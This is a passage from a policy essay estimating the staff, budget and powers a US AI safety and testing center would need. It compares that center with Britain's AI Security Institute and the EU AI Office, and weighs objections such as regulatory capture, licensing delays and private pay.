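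Stopping a training run would demand more of officials than anything else on the list. Suppose a developer is training on 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each. Mistakenly idling them for a week would cost about $34 million, so the agency would need people who could assess the evidence within days and defend their conclusions against the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, even a well-staffed regulator with the power to stop training runs might not be enough.

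| Proposal | Main job | Power over developers | Protection from pressure | Staff and money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | voluntary tests and standards | none | basis in statute | $20 million, about 44 people | approved in committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | also licenses private verifiers | compulsory audits, fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking transparency rules | statute and fee income | $100 million, about 220 people | not introduced |
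| Research centers as assessors | check the NSA's tests | none | no money from developers, but the Defense Department sponsors them | extra work under existing contracts | think tank proposal |
| Review board | explain major incidents | would need power to demand records | would need fixed terms | would need full-time investigators | proposed in November |
| Commission | recommend a law | none | members from several sectors and both parties | perhaps 80 people for six months | proposed in an article |
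| Agency on the nuclear model | license and inspect | could refuse or withdraw a licence | several members from both parties | the NRC has about 2,800 people | suggestion |
| Amodei's outline | test models and watch training | could block training | evaluators from outside the company | testers, plus evaluators at each developer | outline |

### The British institute

Britain's AISI is the closest working example of an enlarged CAISSI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISSI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes half of CAISSI's loan, for an American budget of $15 million, while ABC News uses only the $10 million appropriation. AISI has put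 its own funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The America First Policy Institute puts the ratio at more than ten to one by comparing all the money committed to each body over several years.

Britain's AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, and has reported employing over 100 technical people. Its 2025 job advertisements offered researchers roughly £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. The upper figure, about $193,000, is almost exactly the top of the General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale. Salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, so the same pay is somewhat more competitive there, but pay alone doesn't explain why the institute can recruit.

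Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute has no power to regulate. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic credit it in their model reports with finding several vulnerabilities, which they then had a chance to fix. Its influence within government comes partly from its leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Congress could fund a staff of this size for CAISI, but it could not as easily ensure that a president would listen to them.

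### The European office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Only some work on the safety of general-purpose models, while others promote the use of AI or help carry out the rest of the AI Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, through an API or, if necessary, with access to the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine companies that don't comply. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the rules. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how well the office uses them.

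The EU's AI Office relies heavily on outsiders for technical work. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also formally alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk. An alert can lead the Commission to demand information or test the model. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An American agency could copy this arrangement if it had staff who could judge the results.

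### How many people one American unit would need

Recent events call for a body that both tests new models and investigates incidents at the companies that make them, and neither of these two quite does that. The estimate below is for a single American unit that tests ten models and investigates twenty incidents a year, with full access to the evidence. It assumes that each employee has 44 working weeks a year after holidays, leave and training.

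Each test would take eight weeks: two to prepare, four with the model, and two to check fixes and write up the results. It would need 13 people, with two for each of five subjects (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, the behaviour of agents, and safeguards), two engineers to run the software, and a leader. Four of the incidents would be as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

| Work | Assumption | Person-weeks | People |
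|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ten models | 13 people for 8 weeks each | 1,040 | 24 |
| Four major incidents | 6 people for 12 weeks each | 288 | 7 |
| Sixteen smaller incidents | 3 people for 4 weeks each | 192 | 4 |
| Building and replacing tests | 3 people for each of five subjects, all year | 660 | 15 |
| Law, security and administration | one for every six technical employees | | 9 |
| Total | | | 59 |

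At about $455,000 each, 59 people would cost $27 million a year, the same amount the president requested for the center for fiscal 2027. That total includes only about $1.8 million for computing, or $180,000 for each model if the tests used all of it. Tests in which agents work for hours or days could easily need several times as much computing, so $30 million to $35 million is a safer estimate. If ten of the incidents were major instead of four, the unit would need about eight more investigators.

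New models also don't arrive at even intervals. If ten a year arrived independently of one another, three or more tests would overlap about 20% of the time, and four or more about 7%. Even with its test builders helping, the unit could staff only three tests at once, so it would be short of staff about 7% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because companies often release models in response to one another.

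The estimate leaves out most of CAISI's present work on standards and foreign models, any licensing of private verifiers, and evaluators stationed inside companies. It also leaves out deployers such as the benefits office, whose failures another agency would have to handle. A $20 million center could not do all the work in the estimate even if it dropped everything else, while a $100 million center could do it with a good deal of money left over. Hiring would also take time, since a center that started with 25 people and added a net three a month would need nearly a year to reach 59. Bullock argues for building federal capacity before an emergency for much the same reason.

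### The case against a regulator

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually describes an agency that comes to serve the companies it regulates, but critics of AI companies also use it when a leading firm asks for rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This criticism has some merit, because a compliance cost of $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. A leading company may also help write tests that suit its own methods.

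Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of self-interest. But the company's June framework would exempt most start-ups, and a limit on how quickly a company may use its best model to build the next would bind the leaders first. Anthropic's motives matter less than who sets the tests. A regulator that employed its own test builders and barred staff from moving straight to the companies they had examined would be harder to capture than one that took its benchmarks from industry, as a very small center more or less has to.

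Delay is a more serious worry for a full licensing agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years, from 2017 to 2023, to certify NuScale's small reactor design. A frontier model that waited even one year would be obsolete before anyone could use it, and businesses trying to repair weaknesses in their software would have to do without it. Congress could set a deadline, for example by allowing a release after 30 days unless the agency objected with reasons. The agency would then need enough testers to examine each model in time, or models would be released unexamined. Companies can also face sudden delays without a regulator, as June's export controls showed.

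Competing with private pay is perhaps the hardest problem to solve with a statute. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The Great American AI Act draft would let the center pay up to the vice president's salary, about $290,000, which is about 50 percent more than the General Schedule maximum but still far below what those companies offer. Paying ten senior people at that rate instead of the General Schedule maximum would add about $1 million a year, so cost is no reason to refuse. Kratsios favors short tours of duty. The America First Policy Institute also suggests a reserve of technologists who would serve up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. Reservists could teach and build tools, but someone who works for OpenAI the rest of the year can't investigate it. The British institute's experience suggests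 that enough good researchers will accept a lower salary if they get early access to models and their work has some effect.

People on opposite sides fear political interference with the center. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to bar it from work on diversity, in case a later administration imposes such work, while critics of the present White House fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Both would benefit from a law that fixed the center's duties and required it to publish its results. The June draft would do only part of this. It would require annual reports on incidents, with the companies' names removed, but the center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had shared. Congress could instead require the center to publish at least a summary of each test within, say, 60 days of a model's release, and to state whether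 anyone outside the center had changed the summary.
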